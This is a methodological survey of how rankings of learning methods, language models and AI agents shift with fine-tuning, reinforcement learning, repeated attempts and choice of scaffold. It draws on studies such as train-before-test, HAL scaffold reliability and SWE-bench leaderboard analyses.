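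A few methods account for most of the odd curves. In the earlier version, the share was 38% for linear discriminant analysis, which separates categories with straight boundaries, but only 1.5% for decision trees. Errors in linear discriminant analysis often rise temporarily when the number of training examples is close to the number of columns in the data. A round of successive halving at that point could eliminate the method just before its errors fall again.

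Other bumps came from a program that trained neural networks on small batches. At certain training-set sizes, the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which disrupted training. On the 72 chosen datasets, giving every column the same average and spread removed these bumps, but rescaling the columns to a fixed range left most of them. An evaluator who knew about the fault could correct it before comparing methods, as METR recommends for spurious failures in tests of AI models.

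Yan and colleagues note that formulas for extending the early part of each curve, which might help spot a slow starter like G, often fail to beat choosing the method with the best latest score. The formulas fit oddly shaped curves especially badly, with errors more than ten times as large on average. The fitted trends in *DataDecide* likewise failed to beat a ranking at one size.

All the methods in the database ran with their default settings. Yan and colleagues left tuning for later work because the database had already taken about 600,000 hours of processor time. Tuning might remove some of the crossings or create new ones, so the results apply to comparisons of methods at their default settings.

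## Language models ranked before and after further training

People who want to adapt a language model to a task often choose one by its benchmark scores at release. Fine-tuning changes some models' scores more than others', partly because some developers have already trained their models on similar tasks.

### Why released models are unequally prepared

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to describe adding material that resembles a benchmark's tasks, such as multiple-choice exam questions, to the first stage of a model's training. They don't consider this malpractice, unlike training on the benchmark's own questions, but they argue that it may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

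Developers can also choose training text to suit particular benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that turns each benchmark example, including its answer, into a short document and searches for similar training text.

Outsiders can't easily correct for any of this because they rarely have access to the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most models have no public figures even for how much of the test appeared in their training data.

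### Train-before-test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed fine-tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and came from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi). The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

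For each benchmark, the procedure was:

1. Take the benchmark's training examples, which are separate from its test questions, and set some aside for validation.
2. Fine-tune every model on the remaining examples, going through them five times. Do this at three learning rates.
3. Keep the version that scores best on the validation examples. If fine-tuning didn't help, keep the original model's score.
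4. Run the test and rank the models.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. To save memory, the researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged.

They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the model rankings from different benchmarks agreed. The table gives the average over all pairs of benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | As released | With five examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
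|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| The ten with over 2,000 test questions | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

On average, two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Small test sets don't explain the low initial agreement, since it was just as low on the larger tests. In the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang (2026) compares ordinary testing to an exam where some students happen to have taken a course on the same material.

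These figures compare one benchmark with another. Zhang and colleagues' published ranks allow a comparison of the same benchmark before and after further training, for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words. Spearman's rho between the early and late ranks is about 0.63. Qwen1.5-14B started one place below a 335-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and rose from 50th to 14th. Qwen2-7B rose from 40th to 10th. Gemma-2-9B was first both times, so someone who chose the early leader would have ended up with the top model.

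The published ranks include adjustments within the margin of error, so small changes in rank mean little. NQ-Open is also an extreme case, because its average tau with the other benchmarks was the lowest of all before fine-tuning, at 0.23, and rose to 0.74. The training and test questions differ, so the large rises probably come mostly from learning how to answer rather than learning new facts.

### Agreement among models of the same size

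Much of the agreement after fine-tuning comes from the wide range of model sizes. A single factor accounts for 86% of the variation in the fine-tuned scores, up from 70% before fine-tuning, and it closely follows the amount of computation used in pretraining.

The next table gives the average tau between benchmarks when Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

| Parameters (billions) | As released | After fine-tuning |
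|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Fine-tuning improved agreement in every group, but often only slightly. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still agreed on only 64% of pairs. The overall figure of 0.76 therefore overstates the agreement a buyer can expect when choosing within one of these groups.

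The model families show the same pattern. Tau rose from 0.25 to 0.88 for the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but only from 0.25 to 0.30 for the Yi models, which used similar amounts of training computation.

The selection of benchmarks may also have made the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. Most of these models were very small.

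### Preparing models without a training set

Many benchmarks have no suitable training examples, and evaluators who substitute other data can get very different results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset.

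Wang and Heckel instead use reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself, in two stages:

1. The model repeatedly answers one question for which the evaluator has the correct answer, and the training program rewards correct responses. This introduces the model to the task and the expected form of answer.
2. The model answers each of the other test questions 32 times. The program rewards the responses that match the most common answer, without using the correct one.

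Suppose 72 is the most common answer to a question, given in 14 of 32 responses. Those 14 responses earn a reward whether or not 72 is right. Rewarding the most common answer helps if a model's most common answer is usually correct.

Wang and Heckel tested the method on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. The correlation between the models' ranks on the two tests rose from 0.58 to 0.91. For the same pair of tests, Zhang and colleagues' supervised version raised tau from 0.55 to 0.84. The two studies used different models and measures of agreement, but in both, the rankings became much more alike. Where rankings already agreed closely, as on GSM8K and a variant of it, they still did after the reinforcement-learning method was applied.

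Training on the test questions could have inflated the scores even without the answers. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. In one comparison, with a small model on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while supervised fine-tuning took about 32 times as long.

The first stage can be essential. On a test of diagnosing patients from their medical records, one model that skipped it ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. The second stage rewards agreement, so a model can earn full reward by always giving the same wrong answer. Wang and Heckel also say the method is unsuitable for tasks such as programming, where agreement between responses is a poor guide to correctness.

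### Rankings for people who won't train the model

One objection to train-before-test is that it measures how well a model learns from fine-tuning, while someone who won't fine-tune the model needs to know how it performs as released.

Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction and recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use and train-before-test for judging its potential. They give three reasons why potential matters. First, benchmarks of the same skill often rank released models differently, so choosing a relevant benchmark isn't enough. Second, no benchmark matches a real application exactly, so a useful ranking has to carry over to new tasks. Third, organisations often adapt a model before using it.

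The third reason is persuasive for organisations that fine-tune their models. The first two show that a ranking of released models may not carry over to a user's own task, but train-before-test doesn't solve that problem for someone who won't fine-tune. That user needs to know how the released models compare, whereas train-before-test shows that rankings of fine-tuned models agree with one another.

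Earlier training on a task can also be a real advantage to users, as when people use a model for mathematics and its developer trained it on a lot of mathematics. Train-before-test deliberately reduces that advantage. It also can't include commercial models whose providers don't allow fine-tuning.

### Perplexity as a predictor

Fine-tuning every candidate is expensive, so developers would like to predict the late ranking from measurements of the original models. The traditional measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

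$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

Among Zhang and colleagues' base models, perplexity rankings before fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so perplexity put about 89% of pairs in the right order. For models already trained to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51. That training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

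Perplexity did much worse when Zeng, Hui and colleagues compared models of the same size in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025). They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, varying the text and the training objective. They then fine-tuned all 50 versions on three kinds of task: common-sense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory.

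The table shows how often each measure picked the better model after fine-tuning, as a percentage. Guessing would score 50%.

| Predictor | Common sense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Score with five examples, on the document tasks | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| Classifier combining five measures | 75 | 73 | 75 |

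The first three rows cover all 1,225 pairs of models. The classifier is a program that learned from some of the models how to pick the better one of a pair, so its figures cover only the remaining models. On those same models, the third predictor scored 69%, 72% and 68%, so the classifier was clearly ahead on two of the three tasks.

Ordinary perplexity was worse than guessing, as the model with the worse perplexity was the better one after fine-tuning about two times in three. A likely reason is that the models had different training objectives. Some had learned to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures, and others had learned to fill in missing passages. The next-token models could therefore have had better perplexity without being better after fine-tuning.

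Zeng and colleagues' results are consistent with the high tau that Zhang and colleagues found for base models. Zhang and colleagues' models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models usually have both lower perplexity and better results after fine-tuning. Perplexity can therefore help rank models of different sizes but still fail to predict which of two models of the same size will do better after fine-tuning.

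Testing a model on the target task before fine-tuning wasn't always the best predictor either. Scores on the memory questions, with a few examples in the prompt, correctly predicted which model would be better after fine-tuning on those questions only 47% of the time. Scores on the document tasks predicted this correctly 70% of the time.

Even the classifier was close to chance for the fifth of pairs that differed least after fine-tuning, but it was right about 90% of the time for the fifth that differed most. It was more useful for making a shortlist, because its top seven or eight models always included the best one. A developer could therefore fine-tune only those.

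### Transferability scores

A transferability score predicts how well a model will do on a new task from how it represents examples of that task. LogME, which You and colleagues developed, is a well-known example. For each candidate model, it works as follows:

1. Run labelled examples of the new task through the model without changing its weights.
2. Record the list of numbers, called features, that the model produces for each example.
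3. Calculate how well a simple linear formula could predict the labels from those features.

The calculation averages over many possible formulas instead of using only the best-fitting one. A model with many features can often fit a small set of labels by chance, so the best fit alone would favour such models. If $F$ stands for the features, $y$ for the labels and $w$ for the weights in the formula, the score for $n$ examples is

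$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\alpha,\beta}\;\ln\int p(w\mid\alpha)\,p(y\mid F,w,\beta)\,dw.$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how large the weights are likely to be, and $\beta$ controls how much random error the formula allows in the labels. A high score means that a wide range of plausible weights would predict the labels well.

In tests by You and colleagues, LogME predicted the order of models after fine-tuning better than earlier transferability scores did, and it could be thousands of times faster than fine-tuning. But it judges a model's features before fine-tuning, which can change them, so it can still misrank models. Like Zeng and colleagues' classifier, it is safest when used to choose a shortlist for fine-tuning.

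### When longer training makes a model worse to fine-tune

A base model can keep improving during training while the models fine-tuned from its later versions get worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The base model's scores rose throughout training. But after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the final checkpoint did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on several standard tests. Overall, it performed about as well as a fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

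A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best base score would therefore have picked the wrong one to fine-tune. Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so unequal tuning doesn't explain the result.

They attribute this to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the same change to a model's weights does more damage after longer training. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text and added random noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

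These invented perplexities show how the best checkpoint can change:

| Training text | Before fine-tuning | Damage from fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Medium | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Long | 17 | 4 | 21 |

From medium to long, the base model improves by 1, but the damage from fine-tuning grows by 2. Gentler fine-tuning would reduce the damage, but the model might learn less of the new task.

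The evidence from OLMo-1B has a weakness: all its checkpoints came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in their latest learning rate as well as in how long they had trained. The experiments with smaller models removed this difference by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and the effect remained.

OLMo-1B performed worse after fine-tuning when it had been pretrained on more than roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens did not show this decline, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. The larger model might also decline with more pretraining, but the experiments don't settle this. The type of fine-tuning also matters. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to work with images, versions with longer pretraining kept improving on image tasks but lost more of their ability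 on some text tests.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Developers of reasoning models often fine-tune them on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning. They could save computation by applying reinforcement learning only to the model that scores best after fine-tuning. This could pick the wrong model if the top scorer has already made most of the gains that reinforcement learning can provide.

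Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Wang and Heckel, found that further reinforcement learning greatly improved base models but barely improved models already fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. A score taken before this training may therefore overstate a fine-tuned model's eventual lead over a base model.

Wang and Heckel measured how much of such a lead remains after every model goes through their two-stage method. One comparison was between a Llama base model and Oat-Zero-3B, a version that other researchers had already trained with reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages.

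| Test | Base, early | Oat-Zero, early | Base, late | Oat-Zero, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.6 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 46.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 12.5 |

Oat-Zero stayed ahead of the base model on both tests, but it lost most of its lead. On MATH500, the base model's gap was 43.6 points larger than Oat-Zero's, which cut Oat-Zero's lead from 49.4 points to 5.8. The early scores come from the original papers and the late ones from Wang and Heckel's tests, so different test settings may explain some of the changes, including the drop in Oat-Zero's score.

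The specially trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B began an average of 27 points ahead of the base model, but after the two-stage method the average lead almost vanished and the base model beat several of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's answers, stayed ahead. So an early lead from fine-tuning can last, perhaps when the model learns something from the training data that the base model couldn't find through its own attempts.

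Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. Their experiment shows that a short period of training can remove most of the difference, but the training was reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it may have improved the base model's reasoning as well as its familiarity with the format. The experiment also doesn't directly test the developer's choice between several fine-tuned models. Testing this would require giving each model the same full course of reinforcement learning and comparing the rankings before and after.

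### When the base model wins with more attempts

A ranking can also change without any further training if evaluators allow more attempts, as it did in van Adrichem and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

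The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has ten problems. A model trained with reinforcement learning has a 90% chance of solving each of six problems and no chance on the other four. Its base model has a 60% chance on each of four problems, a 10% chance on each of five and no chance on one.

| Attempts per problem | Reinforcement-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
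| 1 | 54% | 29% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 73% |
| 100 | 60% | 90% |

The trained model is much more reliable on the problems it can solve, but extra attempts soon stop helping it. For five of the problems, the base model rarely succeeds on a single attempt but will almost certainly solve each one at least once in a hundred attempts. The two models tie at five attempts, and the base model leads when both are given more.

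Evaluators don't know $p$, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample. If $c$ of $n$ attempts were correct, and $k$ is no larger than $n$, an unbiased estimate is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With one correct answer in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting $p = 0.1$ into the first formula gives 41%, and on average that shortcut underestimates pass@k.

Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of reversal in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. According to Wang and Heckel's summary, Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes models better at producing solutions they could already find, without adding new patterns of reasoning.

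That interpretation has two difficulties. A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct, and more attempts give a model more chances to guess. Someone guessing at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Guessing is much less of a problem when answers are long or a program checks every step.

A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can tell which attempt is correct. A programmer with good automated tests can generate 100 programs and keep one that passes, so the base model could be the better choice. A person who asks a question once and cannot check the answer should prefer the model that scores higher on a single attempt.

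Wang and Heckel's later results partly support Yue and colleagues. If brief training brings a base model close to its reinforcement-trained versions, the base model could probably already produce many of the correct solutions, though not reliably. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead, which suggests that some kinds of training add abilities that are harder to bring out of the base model. Because the two-stage method rewards the most common answer, it may not bring out a correct answer that the base model gives only once in a hundred attempts.

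## AI agents ranked under different scaffolds and budgets

An AI agent is a language model working inside a scaffold, so developers can change an agent's score without changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a scaffold made by the model's developer. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard scaffold. Anyone who compared one model's score in Claude Code with another's in the standard scaffold could easily mistake a difference between scaffolds for a difference between models.

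Changing the scaffold affects the ranking only if it helps some models more than others. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialised scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points.

### What a scaffold does in one task

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent must collect trade records from a simulated online database and submit a clean list. The database delivers the records one page at a time, sometimes fails, and mixes in duplicates and rows of totals. The table compares a scaffold that handles most of these problems with one that leaves them to the model.

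| Event | Scaffold handles it | Model handles it |
|---|---|---|
| A request fails | The scaffold waits and tries again | The model sees the error and decides what to do |
| A page arrives | The scaffold removes duplicates and totals | The model has to spot and remove them |
| More pages remain | The scaffold fetches them all | The model asks for each page |
| The data are complete | The scaffold assembles and submits the list | The model writes out the list and submits it |

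The benchmark's original scaffold was of the first kind. With it, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8, so the scores measured almost nothing about the models.

The researchers then left these decisions to the models. They also replaced the scoring program, which had checked the format of the list but not whether the records were correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both changes were needed to separate the models. With the original scaffold, the new scoring program still gave every model the same score, because the scaffold submitted identical records whichever model it used.

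The weakest models could have handled the faults well and still scored zero, because they also had to write out the whole cleaned list. A scaffold can hide real differences between models by doing too much, or create differences unrelated to the skill being measured by doing too little.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rankings depend on the scaffold. Its main data were 29,923 task attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests agents on nine benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, scientific work, customer service and general assistance. The data include 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model.

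For each benchmark, the researchers modelled the probability $p$ that an attempt succeeds as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + u_i + u_m + u_a + u_{im} + u_{ia} + u_{ma}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the average level, and $u_i$, $u_m$ and $u_a$ are the effects of the task, the model and the scaffold. The last three terms are interactions. For example, $u_{ma}$ is positive if a model does better in a particular scaffold than its general strength and the scaffold's general quality would predict. The variance of each term measures how much it contributes to differences in results. Many combinations of model and scaffold were missing from the data, so the researchers used Bayesian methods, which give a wide range of plausible values when there is little data.

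They found that a ranking's reliability depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. Someone choosing a complete system, meaning a model in a particular scaffold, can treat the scaffold's contribution as a real advantage, and the reliability of these rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine benchmarks. Reliability was only 0.148 to 0.841 for choosing a model to use in other scaffolds, which requires differences that last when the scaffold changes.

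### Inter-scaffold reliability

Hardy and colleagues also introduced a measure called inter-scaffold reliability. It is the expected correlation between models' scores in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same $n$ tasks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}.$$

The numerator contains the differences between models that both scaffolds share, which are the models' general strength, $\sigma_M^2$, and their suitability for the chosen tasks, $\sigma_{IM}^2$. The denominator adds what can differ between scaffolds, which is how well each model suits each scaffold, $\sigma_{MA}^2$, and the remaining random variation, $\sigma_e^2$. This kind of statistical model fixes $\sigma_e^2$ at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. A scaffold's general quality doesn't appear because it raises or lowers all models together.

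Suppose the variance is 1 for models, 0.5 for models by scaffolds and 0.5 for models by tasks. With 50 tasks,

$$\rho = \frac{1 + 0.01}{1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.066} \approx 0.64.$$

The next table shows what happens with other numbers of tasks, and with a smaller model-by-scaffold variance.

| Tasks | Model-by-scaffold variance 0.5 | Model-by-scaffold variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
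| 200 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Adding tasks reduces the two terms divided by $n$, but it doesn't change how well a model suits a scaffold. Beyond 50 tasks, the values in the middle column barely improve. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that two scaffolds put about 72% of model pairs in the same order.

These invented variances are realistic. Hardy and colleagues analysed all nine benchmarks together, and their average estimates imply roughly the same agreement on a single benchmark, 0.64 with 50 tasks and 0.67 with unlimited tasks. This calculation counts a model's particular strength on the benchmark as part of its ability.

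For the same number of attempts, testing each model in more than one scaffold ranks models more reliably than running more tasks in a single scaffold. With the first set of variances, 50 tasks in one scaffold give a ranking with a reliability of 0.63, and 100 tasks raise it only to 0.65. Running 25 tasks in each of two scaffolds also takes 50 attempts per model and gives 0.75.

With the same variances, a ranking of complete systems can also be very reliable. If the scaffold variance and the task-by-scaffold variance are both 0.5, Hardy and colleagues' formula for systems gives a reliability of 0.96 with 50 tasks, because differences between scaffolds now count as real differences between systems.

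### How much agreement the benchmarks showed

Inter-scaffold reliability was lowest, at 0.151, on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites. It was highest, at 0.852, on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers. If scores are normally distributed, these figures mean that about 55% and 82% of model pairs, respectively, keep the same order across scaffolds. The number of tasks doesn't explain the difference, since Online-Mind2Web has 300 and CORE-Bench Hard has 45.

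Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. Six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds, and the other three had three. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, 13 models were tested in only 14 model-scaffold combinations, so only one model was tested with both scaffolds.

The scaffolds weren't a random sample either. Most benchmarks had one general-purpose scaffold and one or two built for that benchmark, so an evaluator choosing between two good specialised scaffolds might see more agreement. Closely matched models make $\sigma_M^2$ small, so agreement between their rankings will be low even with a well-made test.

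There is firmer evidence that adding more tasks would help little. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would rise by no more than 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

An evaluator who wants to measure agents' general ability can also spread the tasks over several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 with the same number of tasks. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost around $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for all of HAL.

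The adjusted model ranking agreed better on average with four outside benchmarks than a ranking by simple average score did, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.79 against 0.46. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the improvement was not clearly larger than chance could produce on any of the four benchmarks.

### Does evidence of stable rankings conflict with this?

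Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports that rankings remain stable when scaffolds change. The study used seven of the nine HAL benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line that had results from 101 agents in 23 scaffolds. The aim was to find a shorter test that ranks agents in the same order as the full one. To check that such a test would work for a new scaffold, Ndzomga followed these steps:

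1. Set aside all the agents that use one scaffold.
2. Find the tasks that between 30% and 70% of the other agents solved.
3. Rank the set-aside agents on those tasks alone, and compare the result with their ranking on the full benchmark.

Spearman's rho between the two rankings averaged 0.93, with 44% to 70% fewer tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, rho was 0.91, although Hardy and colleagues found very little agreement between scaffolds on that benchmark.

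The studies don't conflict, because they compare different rankings. These invented scores show how both results can be true:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 |

A good short test would rank the four agents in the same order as the full test, giving a rho of 1. It would therefore also reproduce the reversal between scaffolds, where A beats B in scaffold X but loses to it in scaffold Y. Ndzomga varies the tasks with each agent's scaffold fixed, whereas Hardy and colleagues' measure compares scaffolds on the same tasks.

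Ndzomga's result supports Hardy and colleagues' other finding, that complete systems rank reliably. It probably overstates the agreement somewhat, because the tasks in the short test also count towards the full score. The result also shows that scores are less stable than rankings. On Online-Mind2Web, predictions of agents' full scores in a new scaffold could be less accurate than guessing the average score for every agent, even though the predicted ranking was nearly right.

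Together, the studies suggest running fewer tasks and using the savings to test more scaffolds. But the 30–70% rule needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four such tasks, and the short test ranked agents much less accurately there.

### Public submissions to SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified offers a larger set of scaffolds. Its 500 problems come from real software projects, and teams can submit any combination of model and scaffold to its public leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 submissions from 2023 to 2025, of which only 61 clearly identified a single model.

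The median difference between the best and worst result was 15.6 points for models that appeared in at least two scaffolds and 12.0 points for scaffolds that appeared with several models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied the most, from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. The top thirty submissions were within 8.8 points of one another.

The two medians don't show that scaffolds matter more than models. A range tends to grow with the number of results, so a model tested in nine scaffolds will usually have a wider range than a scaffold tested with two models. Results also varied when a team submitted the same model and scaffold more than once, typically by 5.4 points and in one case by 23.2, possibly because the team had improved the scaffold between submissions.

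Liu and colleagues then looked for cases where two scaffolds had each run the same two models. In six of nine comparisons, one scaffold's lead over the other depended significantly on the model. For example, the EPAM AI/Run scaffold beat SWE-agent by 19.0 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 10.2 with Claude Sonnet 4. In other comparisons, changing the model reversed which scaffold scored higher.

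The best scaffold can differ between models without reversing their ranking. Suppose model A scores 60 with scaffold X and 50 with Y, while model B scores 30 with X and 40 with Y. A does better with X and B does better with Y, but A outscores B with both. To choose a model, we need to know whether changing the scaffold shifts the gap between the models enough to reverse their order.

The submissions can't show how often this happens, because each team chose its own combination and some put in far more work than others. Liu and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between any two neighbouring submissions in the top thirty, so a change of order there could easily be due to chance.

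### Two controlled comparisons

Starace ran the same five models in each of three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions, so the models' rankings can be compared directly across scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model takes separate roles to plan, act and check the answer. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, it must write a complete plan before using any tools, then carries it out.

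The table gives percentages correct on the 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. It leaves out attempts affected by a software fault. The last two columns show the average and the best score across the three scaffolds.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
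| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 74.0 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 65.9 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 50.7 |

Each scaffold has a different winner, but only the top three models change places; Sonnet is always fourth and Haiku always last. Any two scaffolds agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs of models, a Kendall's tau of 0.60. Someone who chose GPT-5.5 because it led in ReAct, then moved it to its best scaffold, would get a score 3.8 points lower than the best Gemini system's.

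Even this result depends on how an evaluator treats the fault, which ended some of the Claude models' attempts early. If those attempts count as wrong, Opus falls to 69.8% and 65.5% in the two planning scaffolds and ranks third in all three scaffolds. Any two scaffolds then put at least nine of the ten pairs of models in the same order. The fault had nothing to do with the models' reasoning, which is a good reason to exclude those attempts. But it tended to occur after the software had shortened the record of an attempt, so excluding them may remove longer and harder attempts and make the Claude models look slightly better than they were.

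The two planning scaffolds had the same tools as each other, but ReAct's were different. Even when the faulty attempts are excluded, a different system ranks first under each planning scaffold. However, with only 86 questions, the order of the top three remains uncertain.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report more frequent changes in ranking when testing three models with three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold could not retry a failed action or check the work. The improved one shortened the context and retried failures, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Each model made two attempts at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Scores are percentages.

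| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Three pairs of models compared across three pairs of scaffolds make nine comparisons, and the order of the models reversed in six. Even three equally good models, ranked at random in each scaffold, would produce 4.5 reversals on average. In the minimal scaffold, GPT-5.4 had only five more successes than GLM-5.1 in 200 attempts.

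The researchers calculated that scaffolds accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models did. They had deliberately chosen models with similar scores and included a very basic scaffold, which both raised the ratio, and they don't claim that it applies elsewhere. But every model gained at least 8.5 points from the minimal scaffold to the full one, more than the difference between any two models using the same scaffold.

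### When a scaffold narrows the differences between models

On the harder GAIA questions, two scaffolds helped Opus more than the less capable Haiku, although Starace had expected scaffolds to matter less for more capable models. The planner-actor-rater scaffold raised Opus by 28 points over ReAct and Haiku by 19. The planner-then-executor scaffold raised Opus by 27 points and lowered Haiku by 7. One possible reason is that a plan helps only a model that can write a good one and follow it.

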